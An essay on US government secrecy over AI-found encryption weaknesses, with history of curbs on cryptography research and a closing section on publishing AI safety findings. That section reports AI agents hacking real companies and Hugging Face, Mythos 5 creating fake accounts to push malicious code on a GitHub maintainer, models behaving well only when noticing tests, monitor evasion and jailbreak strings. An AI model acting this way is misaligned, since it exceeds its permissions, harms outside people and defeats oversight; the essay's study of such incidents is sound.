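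A 2020 directive from CISA made federal agencies accept reports of flaws in their websites and other systems, and CISA promised not to send the reports it collected to the equities process, according to Bradbury in *CISA launches security bug reporting program*. Gold Eagle could make the same promise, but the equities process decides whether to tell the maker about a flaw, and the charter doesn't forbid an agency to exploit the flaw while the maker is repairing it. The Carnegie Mellon team normally gives makers 45 days before it publishes, which is long enough for a skilled agency to get into a network and stay there. To prevent this, Gold Eagle would also have to promise that no reported flaw would be used for spying or attack.

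Until Gold Eagle makes such a promise, a lab whose model finds a serious flaw can tell the maker first and the clearinghouse afterwards. This gives the government less of a head start, but also makes it harder for officials to warn power companies and hospitals in time.

### What an agency learns from early access

Early access under the executive order could give an agency the same sort of head start. Suppose an NSA tester asks an unreleased model to examine Windows and the model finds a new flaw. The charter seems to require the NSA to submit the flaw, since the charter applies however the government learned of it. But the board could vote to keep it secret. A badly drafted nondisclosure agreement might also help the NSA avoid disclosure, because the charter lets agreements with private companies restrict what the government reveals.

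The charter fits other discoveries less well. Its definition of a flaw was written for conventional computer systems and may not include jailbreaks. An agency that discovers a reliable jailbreak could tell the lab, or keep it and later use it to get hacking help from the public version of the model without the lab's knowledge. If a tester learns a new way to attack a network by watching the model work, there is no flaw to submit.

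The order allows "use" requirements on early access, so a lab could negotiate a ban on using anything from the tests for espionage. But the order doesn't specify what the requirements must be, and section 5(c) gives companies no right to enforce the order against the government. No public rule clearly stops an agency from using what it learns. A lab's protection therefore depends on the terms of its own agreement and on whether it could discover a breach.

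A useful term would require the agency to report every software flaw it finds using the model to the software's maker before the model is released. After release, many more people can run the same search, so others are more likely to find the same flaws. Repairing them by then would be the best use of the government's 30 days. An agency that was exploiting the flaws instead would have a reason to want the release delayed. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but the NSA's director decides which models the scheme covers, and his agency could benefit from a delay.

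## Government limits on private research, from cryptography to AI

In the autumn of 2026 the NSA asked three frontier labs to stop using AI to look for weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption. Such weaknesses take much longer to deal with than faulty programs, which their makers can often repair within days, because thousands of products may depend on the same mathematics. The government could not simply classify the labs' results, because it had not commissioned the research and the 2009 executive order on classification covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls. To restrict anyone else's findings, officials need a more specific law or the finders' cooperation, and in cryptography they have tried both.

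### Nuclear secrets, patents and exports

The Atomic Energy Act goes furthest in restricting private research. Since 1946 it has treated information about how to design nuclear weapons or produce their fuel as secret from the moment anyone works it out, a principle known as "born secret". This applies even to a physicist who sketches a bomb design at home and has had no contact with the government. Sharing such information can be a crime, and the government can ask a court to forbid its publication.

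In March 1979, the US government asked a court to stop *The Progressive*, a small magazine in Wisconsin, from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. Its author, the freelance journalist Howard Morland, had roughly worked this out from published material, interviews and factory tours. Judge Robert Warren blocked the article. He reasoned that wrongly allowing publication might lead to "thermonuclear annihilation for us all", while wrongly blocking it would only restrict free speech.

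The ban lasted about six months. In that time, a researcher found secret reports on bomb design on the open shelves of a library at Los Alamos, and Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, set out much of Morland's material in a letter to a senator. When a Madison newspaper printed Hansen's letter in September, the government dropped the case. No higher court had ruled on whether the born-secret principle is constitutional, and none has settled the question since.

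Patent law gives officials a narrower power. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office shows defence agencies any application that might affect national security. If an agency objects, the office must withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. The order lasts a year, but the agency can keep renewing it. An inventor who discloses the invention can lose the patent and go to prison for up to two years. The Federation of American Scientists reported about 6,000 orders in force in the early 2020s, most of them renewals.

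In April 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, received such an order for a cipher device. Carl Nicolai and three other inventors in Seattle received one for a device that scrambled telephone and radio conversations. Davida and his chancellor protested publicly, and the government withdrew his order within about two months. Nicolai's group, which had no university to support it, waited until October for its order to be withdrawn.

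A later order showed that this power suits mathematics poorly. In January 1987 the patent office imposed secrecy on a method of proving one's identity without revealing a password. Its inventors, Uriel Feige, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir, were Israelis who had done the work in Israel and had already described it at conferences. The order in effect barred foreigners from sharing their own published research with other foreigners. The government soon withdrew it, reportedly after the NSA itself intervened.

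Export law caused the longest fight. Until the 1990s the United States listed most encryption software as a munition, and explaining technical data to a foreigner could count as exporting it, even in an American lecture hall. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the engineers' society IEEE to warn that its conferences might be breaking the law. The agency said he had acted on his own. Martin Hellman of Stanford was due to present work with two students that October. Stanford's lawyer was less confident of protecting the students than of protecting Hellman, so Hellman gave the talks himself while the students stood beside him.

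The Justice Department privately advised in 1978 that using export rules to stop private scientists from publishing their ideas about cryptography was unconstitutional. The rules stayed in place. In 1994 the State Department decided that anyone could export a textbook with encryption programs printed in it, but that a disk containing the same programs was a munition.

Daniel Bernstein, who later helped show how an attacker could exploit the NSA's random-number generator, challenged these rules in court. As a graduate student at Berkeley he wrote a cipher called Snuffle, and the State Department told him in 1993 that he needed a licence to publish it. He sued in 1995. A federal judge held that source code is speech and that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint, meaning a ban on speech before it occurs. Among other faults, the system set no firm deadline for officials to decide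 and gave applicants no proper way to challenge decisions in court.

An appeals court agreed by two votes to one in May 1999, but withdrew its opinion so that more judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules in January 2000, before the rehearing. Bernstein got most of what he wanted, but the case left no binding precedent.

Export rules now generally exempt published information and basic research that its authors are free to publish. A lab that promises the NSA to keep a finding to itself gives up that freedom, so it may lose the exemption and need a licence to discuss the finding with its own foreign staff.

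### Inman and voluntary review

Vice Admiral Bobby Ray Inman became director of the NSA in July 1977, just as universities were beginning to produce important cryptography. Hellman and his colleague Whitfield Diffie had recently published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets two people who have never met agree on a secret key over an open line. Inman feared that foreign governments would learn from such papers how to protect their messages, or would notice weaknesses the NSA was exploiting. He made his case in interviews and speeches, which was unusual for a director. He wanted the NSA to have the kind of authority over cryptography that the Energy Department has over nuclear research.

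The National Security Agency (NSA) tried to influence cryptography research by paying for it. In 1980 the National Science Foundation told Leonard Adleman, a co-inventor of the RSA cipher, that it would not fund part of his work because the NSA wanted to fund it instead. Adleman refused the NSA's money because he didn't know what conditions would come with it. After he complained publicly, the foundation continued to fund cryptography research itself.

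Inman then asked for a compromise. The American Council on Education, which represents universities, convened a group that included Hellman, Davida and the NSA's general counsel. In February 1981 the group recommended voluntary prepublication review. Authors would send the NSA their papers at about the time they submitted them to a journal. The agency would reply promptly and, if it wanted something changed or left out, explain why as far as secrecy allowed. An author who disagreed could appeal to a five-member panel, with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser from the council's nominees. The panel could only advise, and authors were free to ignore the NSA's request or not send their papers.

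Davida was the only member to dissent. He argued that even voluntary restraint would put people off a subject that banks and ordinary computer users increasingly needed.

Researchers sent in papers during the first few years, and the agency seldom objected. Inman, by then deputy director of the CIA, wanted to go further. In January 1982 he told a scientific meeting that other fields, including computing, lasers and crop forecasting, should consider similar reviews, or Congress might impose something worse. Scientists reacted badly, and that autumn a National Academy of Sciences panel concluded that, for most university research, scientific progress did more for the country's security than secrecy. In 1985 President Reagan made it policy that government-funded basic research should stay unrestricted unless officials formally classified it.

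The review of cryptography papers faded without being abolished. It had never included foreign researchers, and a paper had often reached dozens of colleagues before the NSA saw it. In 1989 the agency asked Xerox not to publish a paper on fast ciphers by Ralph Merkle, one of the two students who stood next to Hellman in 1977. Someone who had received a copy gave it to John Gilmore, a programmer and activist. He posted it on the internet, and the NSA dropped the matter.

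### The pause of 2026

The present dispute began in private talks. According to VandeHei, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The talks began in the summer. The labs had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

Anthropic was still publishing attacks at that point. On 28 July it released two that its Mythos model had found (Green, 2026, *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results*). One was against HAWK, a digital signature scheme. The other improved on known attacks against a shortened version of AES, the cipher that replaced the Data Encryption Standard. Cryptographers often attack shortened ciphers to gauge the full version's safety margin.

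Anthropic had stopped its AI-powered cryptography work by October at the NSA's request, and Google's came to a standstill in November, according to a Reuters report carried by Geo News (*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). OpenAI also paused its work in November, according to Wheatley (*NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, 2026). The agency wanted any further research confined to a small team that would coordinate closely with it, according to a New York Times report cited by Faisal (*NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, 2026).

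All of this comes from anonymous sources. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) traces how it emerged, from The Information's story about OpenAI to later reports by The New York Times, Axios and Reuters. The accounts agree that the NSA asked for a pause, but not on whether all the labs complied. VandeHei wrote that this was unclear, while Reuters' sources said that all three had complied.

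On 2 December the NSA told the owners of military and intelligence systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Those computers could solve some of the mathematical problems that today's encryption depends on. The agency explained that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). A joint statement by the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director's office said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Neither the advisory nor the joint statement named the affected systems.

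Eight companies, including the three labs, endorsed the NSA's advice the same day. In *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, Paoletto quotes a cryptographer who called such a warning from the agency "quite rare". VandeHei reported that the labs had expected the warning later but were pleased. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, lost more than a fifth of its value.

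In their own statement on 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic said that the weaknesses had always existed in the underlying mathematics and that the new post-quantum standards did not share them. The companies said they had consulted officials closely about the content and timing of any disclosure, and had stressed that speed mattered as well as care. They also said they were changing their commercial and internal models so that these would not help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. The statement does not mention a pause.

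A day later, Reuters reported that the NSA was considering going further. Under proposals it had shared with the companies, people in the AI industry would need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work. The companies would have to limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in encryption. The NSA would also be the first to see any significant code-breaking result.

Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal rules, how widely they would apply or who would enforce them. Existing law would support them only in part. The Atomic Energy Act covers only nuclear information, so a born-secret rule for cryptography would need a new statute, which Inman never got. A patent secrecy order requires a patent application, which a lab can choose not to file. Export controls are a likelier basis, and the Commerce Department showed in June how quickly it could use them against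 Anthropic. Such controls might keep unpublished findings from foreign employees, which would have much the same effect as requiring clearances. But it is hard to see how they would entitle the NSA to see a result before anyone else. So far the NSA has not needed to answer these questions, because the labs have done what it asked.

### The results that Anthropic did publish

On 30 November, during its reported pause, Anthropic published results on lattice cryptography, the basis of several of the new post-quantum standards. These results are separate from the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI are keeping secret.

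A lattice is a regular grid of points. In two dimensions, anyone can see which grid point is closest to a pencil mark, but with hundreds of dimensions and an awkward description of the grid, finding that point seems too hard even for quantum computers. Designers can hide a secret in such a problem. The main post-quantum standards use structured lattices, which have extra internal patterns that make encryption faster but might also help an attacker.

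Anthropic's main result is a quantum algorithm that does exploit those patterns. As the lattice grows, the work the algorithm needs grows much more slowly than cryptographers had believed possible, but this may not matter at the sizes people use. Some invented formulas show why. Suppose an old attack on a lattice of size n takes 2^(n/4) steps and a new one takes 2^((log₂ n)³).

| Lattice size | Old attack (steps) | New attack (steps) |
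|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 2²⁵⁶ | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ |
| 65,536 | 2¹⁶³⁸⁴ | 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ |

The new attack is far better against the large lattice but far worse against the small one. The real result follows the same pattern, according to *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) by the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of outside cryptographers. CIRG found that Anthropic's algorithm needs vastly more computation to break the current standards than older attacks, which are already impractical. It expected someone to improve the algorithm soon, but could not say whether the improvements would ever threaten systems in use. It advised organisations to continue moving to the new standards, choose the highest security level they can manage, and make it easy to switch cryptographic methods.

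Anthropic had sent the results to several members of the group on 16 November, so the review took two weeks. On 26 November, *Nature* ran a story speculating about a devastating breakthrough, and the rumours grew worse when the group's website appeared before its findings, according to Knodel's *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (2026). But the results came out with an expert assessment that anyone could compare with the mathematics, and the fear about lattices subsided.

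Nobody could do this for the secret weaknesses, so people guessed. Soghoian (2026) collected some of the guesses in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. Cloudflare's chief executive, whose company had received a briefing, advised people to assume that the problem affected RSA and elliptic curves, the two main families of public-key encryption on the web. A former NSA official said people were reading too much into the warnings. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used encryption library, studied which methods the NSA's guidance had singled out and inferred that the labs might have found an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. Schneier had heard something similar from a source he trusted.

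The lattice review shows that a lab can get a quick, independent judgement of a cryptographic result without giving an intelligence agency control over it. The review doesn't prove that the labs should have published everything, since it was easy to be open about an attack that currently threatens nobody.

### The case for holding back

The strongest reason for restriction is that repairs take a long time. Anthropic and OpenAI have known about the weaknesses longer than almost anyone and employ excellent engineers, yet they don't expect to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum methods until the first half of 2027. A hospital with 15-year-old equipment will need longer. If the labs published a practical attack now, criminals could use it for years against organisations that couldn't defend themselves quickly.

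Theft is also a more serious risk for a mathematical discovery than for a model. A lab can slow down a thief who wants two terabytes of weights by limiting its outgoing connections. A new way to attack a cipher might fit on a few pages, or in the memory of someone who attended the right meeting, so making fewer such discoveries would reduce the risk of theft. Such an attack is also more dangerous than Morland's article in that a reader may need only computers to use it, whereas building a hydrogen bomb requires plutonium.

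OpenAI's Sam Altman has defended the government's role, calling code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and saying that officials were right to decide "who sees what when". His company needs the government's goodwill, having had a launch held back in June, but he could have kept quiet, as Google and Anthropic did when Reuters asked them for comment. His remarks support the government's right to decide but don't necessarily endorse what it decided. The day before the podcast with his remarks came out, OpenAI signed a statement citing a cryptographer's warning against slowing research down.

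That cryptographer is Shafi Goldwasser, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for helping to put cryptography on a mathematical footing. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, accepts that labs should be careful about when they disclose a discovery that threatens systems in use, but she objects to slowing the research itself. She discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her distinction between disclosure and research is a good one. The time needed for repairs is a reason to delay publishing an attack but a poor reason not to look for one, because nobody can start repairing a weakness they don't know about.

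### The case against

Rivals can find the same mathematics. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." History largely supports him, though mathematical secrets can last for years. GCHQ mathematicians secretly discovered public-key cryptography in the early 1970s. One of them, Clifford Cocks, devised essentially the RSA cipher in 1973, four years before Adleman and his colleagues found it independently. The attack that the Data Encryption Standard was built to resist stayed out of the open literature for about 16 years after IBM discovered it. In both cases the rediscoveries were made by people, without any official announcement that there was something to find.

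One of Reuters' sources said that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If the labs found a weakness at the end of October, a Chinese lab 90 days behind would find it in late January, about five months before the end of the period in which Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish protecting their own systems. The labs have not disclosed when they made their discoveries, and the gap on any particular problem could be much longer or shorter than 90 days. Even so, the example suggests that secrecy can allow some time for repairs, but probably not enough for everyone to finish them.

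A pause uses up part of that time. Anthropic has lost nearly two months of research, according to the same source. The loss matters particularly because the world is hurrying to adopt standards based on structured lattices, just after Anthropic's model found a new way to attack them. If the pause extends to work on lattices, the organisations best equipped to test the replacement for today's encryption have stopped testing it. Soghoian said foreign AI companies would continue the research that American ones could not do. *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports a similar argument from industry leaders and independent experts, who insist that controls would harm national security.

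Secrecy also leaves defenders badly informed. A bank that knew which encryption method had weakened, and by how much, could replace that method first, but it has only a general instruction to hurry. Soghoian fears that hasty changes will bring down important systems, in a rush like the one to fix computers before the year 2000 but without the years of planning. His account suggests that the experts who could help are bound to secrecy and would lose access to the findings if they spoke. The NSA did give some technical clues, though mainly for the government's own systems and contractors. Its guidance told operators of sensitive government networks to remove several unapproved encryption methods, some of them common on ordinary websites, according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*.

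The proposed first look at findings raises the old problem of the NSA's dual mission. If the NSA learned of a weakness months before the public, it could spend those months reading messages. The NSA has warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to decrypt later. It could do the same, and it would learn from the first look which data to collect. Soghoian told Reuters that outsiders can never tell whether the NSA's "sword" or its "shield" is in charge, Wheatley reported. He also doubts that the vulnerabilities equities process covers attacks on the mathematics of encryption.

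The NSA may already have known about the weaknesses and been exploiting them. No public evidence shows this, and the agency's recent conduct is some evidence against it. By urging a faster change, the agency is helping to close any such weakness, including on foreign networks that follow American standards. If it had wanted only to protect its own access, it could have said nothing and asked the labs to do the same. But the agency got to decide, and giving it a first look would let it decide every time.

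Of the three proposals, the clearance requirement seems hardest to justify. One of Reuters' sources said the government could classify some foreign cryptographers' own work and then forbid them to read it, much as the patent office tried to do to Shamir and his colleagues in 1987. Limits on customers are easier to defend, and Anthropic and OpenAI are already introducing some. They will stop some criminals, but also some honest engineers who want to test their own products, and they cannot affect models that people run on their own computers. A first look might be reasonable if it came with a short deadline and the lab remained free to consult other experts. Reuters' report does not say whether the NSA has offered either condition.

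### How far the 1970s are a guide

Some parts of the old dispute have returned almost unchanged. An agency with a dual mission again wants control over mathematics that other people discovered. It again relies on voluntary cooperation, though compulsion remains possible. Foreigners again do much of the research or have it within their reach.

But the NSA is asking for more than it did in 1981. Under the voluntary review, cryptographers could study anything, and the agency asked only to see their papers before publication. The 2026 pause stops the research itself.

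The kind of research has also changed. Davida and Nicolai had designed ways to protect messages, so silencing them mainly kept a defence from the public. The labs have found ways to break protections that people already use, and publishing them carelessly could do real harm. Delaying publication is therefore easier to justify now, even though cryptographers learn to build strong ciphers largely by attacking them.

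The government can also control AI research much more easily than Inman could control cryptography. He had to persuade hundreds of academics, many with tenure and most eager to publish, and anyone could do the work with pencil and paper. In 2026 the most capable models belong to a few companies that need government approval, contracts and goodwill, and the NSA had to ask only three of them. This advantage will shrink as weaker companies catch up and people can download models that are just as good.

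Those who resisted in the 1970s and after would also find it harder to do so inside an AI lab. Davida's chancellor protested with him, and Bernstein could sue because the government was stopping him from publishing his own work. A researcher at Anthropic or Google usually works under an agreement that lets the company decide what to publish. If the company accepts the NSA's request, the researcher has no government order to challenge in court.

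## What secrecy does to AI safety research

The NSA's requests to the labs concerned attacks on encryption, but secrecy can also extend to research on whether AI models are safe. The government can classify the results of its own tests, and labs that accept early testing may have to keep quiet about what officials find. Whether secrecy does more good than harm depends on the finding, since publishing a working jailbreak is much more dangerous than publishing a report that a model lied.

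### Four kinds of safety finding

A criminal or terrorist could learn from the tasks in a test of dangerous abilities and from the model's answers, especially in biology, where a correct answer may be a usable instruction. The score is less useful to them, though it might help them choose a model. Without the score, a hospital can't judge how urgently to replace old equipment, nor can a legislator judge whether a model needs rules.

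Readers also need to know a test's limits. When UK AISI published its results for Mythos Preview, it said it couldn't tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network, because its practice networks did not penalise the model for setting off alarms. AISI later reported a substantial gap between the early version it had tested and the final one, according to *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*. Anyone who saw only the first results would have had an outdated picture.

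Weaknesses in safeguards are riskier to publish, because anyone with an account can try a new jailbreak the same day. But if the finder tells only one lab, the others may not learn that their models have the same weakness. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used freely downloadable models to find strings of apparent gibberish that defeated the models' safeguards. The same strings often worked on chatbots from OpenAI and Google, though rarely on Anthropic's. The researchers warned the companies before publishing. Once a lab has blocked a jailbreak, publishing it does little further harm, except that it can still work on open-weight models people have already downloaded.

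Evidence that a model deceives people or disobeys instructions is hard to misuse, since criminals also want agents that do as they are told. Secrecy would keep it from rival labs, companies that let agents into their systems, and researchers looking for the cause of the behavior. Officials and labs may still want to hide it because it is embarrassing. The 2009 executive order on classification forbids classifying information to conceal an error or prevent embarrassment, but outsiders can't easily tell when someone breaks that rule.

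A foreign military could use safety methods, such as training techniques and programs that monitor an agent's actions, to make its own AI more dependable. Someone who knows exactly what a monitor looks for can also avoid detection. But if a lab keeps a good method secret, other labs will release less safe models, and Americans would benefit from safer Chinese models too. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, publicly described the new locks that prevented unauthorised use of American nuclear weapons, though he did not explain how to build them. He did so partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would copy the idea.

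### CAISI stops publishing test results

CAISI used to publish its findings. In September 2025 it reported that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for American models. Companies could use that comparison to choose a model, and criminals gained little from it because the jailbreak was already well known.

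According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, The Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June 2026, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government implemented Executive Order 14409. Gizmodo described a fight inside the White House over who should review the most powerful models and how much the public should see. Hsiao (2026) noted on 10 June, in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, that the Journal's report had intensified a wider debate in Washington about who should assess such models.

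The reported reason should have stopped applying in August, when officials finished the testing framework. But in November the Associated Press found that CAISI had stopped publishing its research (*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, carried by ABC News, 2026). The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican like Trump, asked in a letter on 30 June for CAISI to resume publishing its research (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He cited its work on the risks of Chinese models and argued that its research helps American companies that build models and benchmarks. His office sent a copy of the letter to the NSA's director.

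CAISI might struggle to publish much even with permission. ABC News reported that it has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and no permanent director. Its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this will lead the centre to soften or withhold findings, while others think being closer to the president could bring it more money.

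CAISI has still published some guidance. In October it joined the NSA and others in issuing the advice on runaway agents (NSA, 2026). In November it released a draft guide to measuring "uplift", which usually means how much a model adds to what people can do without it. The draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is open for comment until 22 February. Outsiders can therefore criticise CAISI's methods but cannot see the results when it uses them on a new model.

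The public now has to rely more on what the companies say about their own systems. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that AI safety claims still rest entirely on companies' own tests or on testers the companies choose. That is overstated, since AISI has continued to publish, but it is close to accurate for the United States.

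### Why mistakes last longer in secret

Classification reduces the number of people who can check a result. Suppose each qualified reader has a 2 percent chance of noticing a particular mistake. With 20 cleared readers, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33 percent. With 200 readers, it is 98 percent. Cleared readers may see more of the data, but each of the 20 would need an 18 percent chance of noticing the mistake to match the larger group.

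One example is the Clipper chip, which the Clinton administration proposed in 1993 to encrypt telephone calls in a way that police could decrypt with legal authority. The NSA kept the chip's cipher secret, and five outside cryptographers who received special access to it found no problem. The next year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, tested a related device and found that users could keep the encryption while defeating the police access. Only a 16-bit check protected the data that police needed, so a computer could find a fake version that passed by trying tens of thousands of possibilities. The panel had concentrated on the cipher, but the flaw was in another part of the system, which Blaze could test without knowing how the cipher worked.

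Even preparing to show work to an outsider can expose a mistake. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and disclosed three cases in which its Claude models had got into real companies' systems without permission. In August it was gathering transcripts for METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, when it found some that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

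Publication can also prompt quick corrections. Three days after releasing a report on the risks of Mythos Preview, Anthropic clarified that its red-teamers had attacked only one key component of a monitoring system. The changelog in Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) doesn't record who noticed the problem.

A lab that learns nothing about its rivals' failures may repeat them. All four of Anthropic's cases happened in tests built by the same outside partner, which had mistakenly connected the models to the internet. Any other lab that bought tests from that partner would want to know. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) recounts a similar problem at OpenAI, whose agents spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and used an unauthorised message board to coordinate the attack. If the NSA has found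 faults like these in the unnamed models that VandeHei wrote about, other labs may not know what to look for.

Researchers without clearances would gradually leave a subject that became classified. A doctoral student can't build on a paper she isn't allowed to read, and would be wise to choose another topic. Many of those excluded would be the foreign researchers American labs rely on. Classification would also affect government testers. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a network through which ten members, including the United States, share methods. Six members, including Japan, France and South Korea, are outside the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, so they would probably find classified American results harder to get.

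### AISI publishes its own accident

AISI's account of an accident in its own laboratory shows what publication can add. In July 2026, AISI was comparing seven models' hacking skills on two practice networks. It gave the agents internet access to download tools and turned off the filters that normally block hacking. Mythos 5 failed to reach its target by the permitted routes. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model then noticed a machine in the practice network contacting GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model found a real project that it believed the machine used, submitted malicious code, and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept the code.

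The maintainer refused. AISI's security staff noticed only because the agent had used Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They stopped the tests within about an hour. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published a week later, found that agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of those runs were among the 43 with Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI admitted that faulty instructions had made some runs seem impossible to solve within the rules, that it had no live monitoring designed for the test, and that it had not told the agents to leave real people alone.

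In October AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses. AISI's researchers recreated the test in simulation to find out whether Mythos had thought it was playing a game. Mythos often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found similar results in other companies' models. They advise testers to take misconduct seriously even when a model seems to think it is in a simulation.

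According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two analyses disagree about whether newer models behaved better in the same situation because training had improved them or because they had noticed that they were being tested. The difference matters because a model that behaves well only when it notices a test is not safe. Outsiders can now compare the arguments and try to settle the question. No outsider seems to have found an error in AISI's figures, though AISI has said it intends to have METR review the incident.

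Some of these benefits didn't depend on publication. AISI and Anthropic could have exchanged their analyses privately. AISI could also have privately tested GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model that attacked more often in simulations than two earlier ones (UK AISI, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). But publication reached people nobody would have thought to brief privately, such as volunteers who decide whether to accept code from strangers. It also gave other testers a reason to check their own records. By the end of August, METR (2026) had done an initial scan of its evaluations and found no evidence of similar hacking.

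Publication probably taught criminals very little, because attackers already knew the trick that Mythos tried. In 2024 a programmer discovered a back door in XZ Utils, a widely used program. The person who hid it had spent years winning the maintainer's trust, with help from accounts that were probably fake.

An outside investigation can also add to what a company publishes about itself. The blogger thezvi (2026) writes in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that OpenAI's own account of the Hugging Face attack left most of the important questions unanswered, and that METR's investigation was far more revealing. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* praised the investigators but criticised the restrictive terms on which OpenAI had given them access.

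### What publication can spoil

AISI's openness may have made its test less useful, much as publishing a benchmark's questions does. A future model trained on descriptions of the agent that harassed a programmer on GitHub might recognise the scenario and behave well only in it. Researchers can put a distinctive string of characters in a document so that labs can filter it out of training data, but this works only if every lab checks for the string, and news articles about the test won't contain it. The problem is worst for evidence of deception, which is otherwise the safest kind of finding to publish.

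Testers can keep their questions secret without hiding everything else. Kelley (2026) reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that in July NIST announced a platform that grades models on data kept exclusively for that purpose. With its classified benchmark, the NSA hides far more than the questions.

Labs may also tell testers more if the testers keep what they learn confidential. A lab might stop giving CAISI access to models without safeguards if every embarrassing result appeared in public a week later. Secrecy is also easier to undo than publication, because an agency can later publish something it wrongly kept secret but can't take back something it wrongly published.

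Serious review can still take place in secret. The American nuclear weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore check each other's classified designs, and each has employed thousands of people for decades. That is a good model for research too dangerous to publish, but AI safety has nothing like it. An intelligence agency with many other duties and a centre with $10 million a year could not replace the researchers whom classification would exclude.

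### The bird flu papers

Biologists had a similar argument in 2011. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The natural virus rarely infected people but had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. The two teams wanted to publish in *Science* and *Nature*.

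In December an American advisory board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments. Officials planned to give those details to approved scientists and health workers. Many flu researchers objected that laboratories in countries with outbreaks needed to know which mutations to look for. In February 2012 a World Health Organization meeting, attended mostly by flu experts, favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

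The board reviewed revised versions in March and reversed itself, voting unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. Fouchier had made clear that the ferrets infected through the air had not died, so the virus seemed less alarming than early reports had suggested. The government had also failed to find a practical way to share the details with only some people. Michael Osterholm, a board member, complained that officials had arranged the meeting to produce this result. Both papers had appeared by the end of June, though Fouchier first had to get a Dutch export licence for his.

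Nobody is publicly known to have used the papers in an attack. This is only weak evidence that publication was safe, because few people want to start a pandemic and fewer have the skill. Typing in a jailbreak takes no skill, so the case for withholding one is stronger. But the second review corrected a misunderstanding about the danger only three months after the first decision.

### Graded release

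The board's original plan is a form of graded release, in which researchers publish their conclusion and general method, hold back details an attacker could use, and review that decision on a fixed date. For AI safety, the rules might look like this.

| Finding | Publish at once | Hold back | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous abilities | Score, number of runs, limits of the test | Tasks and answers | After six months |
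| Weak safeguards | Which safeguards failed, and how often | The working jailbreak | After 90 days |
| Deception or disobedience | What the model did, and in what conditions | Usable attack code, victims' names, full transcripts | After six months |
| Safety methods | The method, and evidence that it works | Exact settings of monitors in use | When the lab replaces the monitor, or after a year |

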